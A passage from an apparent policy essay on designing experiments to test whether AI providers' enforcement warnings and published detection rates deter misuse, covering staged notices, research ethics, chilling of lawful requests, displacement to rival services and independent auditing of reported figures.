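conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 breaks the rules and a warning reduces that by a tenth, n is about 15 million. If the rate is one in 100, n is about 148,000, and if it is one in ten, n is about 13,500. The formula treats conversations as independent, so reviewers should read only one from each user.

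A provider could realistically start by studying people it has flagged before, because they break the rules more often. The result would not apply to the much larger number of people who have never tried to break them. To study that larger group, the provider would need to have a model do most of the reading and people check its work, and even then it could probably detect only a large effect.

A provider that plans to notify every customer can still run an experiment by sending the notices in stages. It could randomly divide its business customers into four groups and notify one group a month. Each month, it would compare the customers it had already notified with those still waiting. Other events, such as the release of a new model, would affect both. The comparison would last only three months, until the provider notified the last group.

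A provider could also use staged notices to test whether news of enforcement spreads. At first, it would notify nobody in some companies and a random half of the staff in others. If the unnotified staff in the second group of companies broke fewer rules than staff in the first, they had probably heard about the notice from colleagues. This would be the closest AI equivalent of the experiment with American tax preparers.

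Testing the odds of detection is harder, because the provider must not lie about them. The provider could give each group a different true statement about the same system, such as the chance of detection per request or the chance over 50 requests. Or it could copy the Bulgarian tax authority, which announced different audit rates and then audited at those rates. For example, it could promise to review 10% of one group's flags and 60% of another's. It should also ask some users what they think the odds are, to find out whether they believed the statement. These questions might remind people of the risk, so the provider should ask them only of a separate random sample.

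If AI users respond as little to the odds of being caught as the Uruguayan firms seemed to, groups C and D will behave alike, and a provider will have little reason to publish its detection rate as a deterrent. If group D breaks more rules than group C, the provider will know that publishing the rate does harm.

### The cost to users and to rivals

These experiments would involve people who have not agreed to take part, which is easier to defend when the groups differ only in the wording of a notice. The provider should block the same dangerous requests in every group and exclude users who seem to be planning serious harm from the experiment. Varying review rates is harder to defend, because victims of misuse by the 10% group would have less protection. A provider should do so only for minor breaches, such as fake product reviews.

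The provider could protect people's privacy by removing names before reviewers read the conversations and deleting the sample afterwards. An outside ethics board should approve the plan and be able to stop the experiment if breaches rise in any group.

A warning can also scare people away from things they are allowed to do. A nurse may stop asking about overdoses, or a security researcher about malware. The provider should measure lawful requests on sensitive subjects as carefully as it measures policy violations, because a warning that prevents 100 fake reviews but also 10,000 useful medical questions would be a failure.

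Displacement could make a warning look more successful than it was. Suppose that breaches in the warned group fall from 500 to 400 at the provider, while the same people's breaches at other companies rise from 200 to 260. The warning would then have prevented 40 breaches, not 100. To measure this, the provider could send its rivals a coded list of participants, and each rival could return only the number of breaches for each group. The companies wouldn't have to share conversations, but they would still learn something about one another's customers. The count would also miss people who had switched to a model on their own computer, so 40 could still be too high.

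### Who checks the figures

A provider that runs such an experiment has an interest in the result. It could try several measures of success and publish the one that looks best. To prevent this, it should publish the plan before the experiment starts, including what counts as a breach and how long the comparison will last, and promise to report the result either way.

The regular statistics also need checking. Bommasani and colleagues warn that social media companies rarely give outsiders enough access to verify their reports. An auditor who received only a finished spreadsheet from an AI provider couldn't verify its figures either. The auditor should draw the random sample, or at least watch the company draw it from the complete records, and have independent reviewers judge part of it again. If the two sets of reviewers often disagreed, readers would know that the reported prevalence depended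 heavily on who reviewed the sample.

The same auditor could see figures that would be risky to publish, such as the detection rate, the recall for each type of misuse and the rate at which banned users return. The provider could then publish only whether each figure had improved since the previous year. Misusers would learn little from that, and the auditor could verify any progress the provider claimed.

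Voluntary checks would probably reach only the companies with the least to hide. Ten of the 23 developers that Wan and colleagues approached did not take part, and one replied that its team was too busy. A legal duty would reach the others, but it would need a regulator with enough staff to repeat the random checks every year, something the American food agencies stopped doing.
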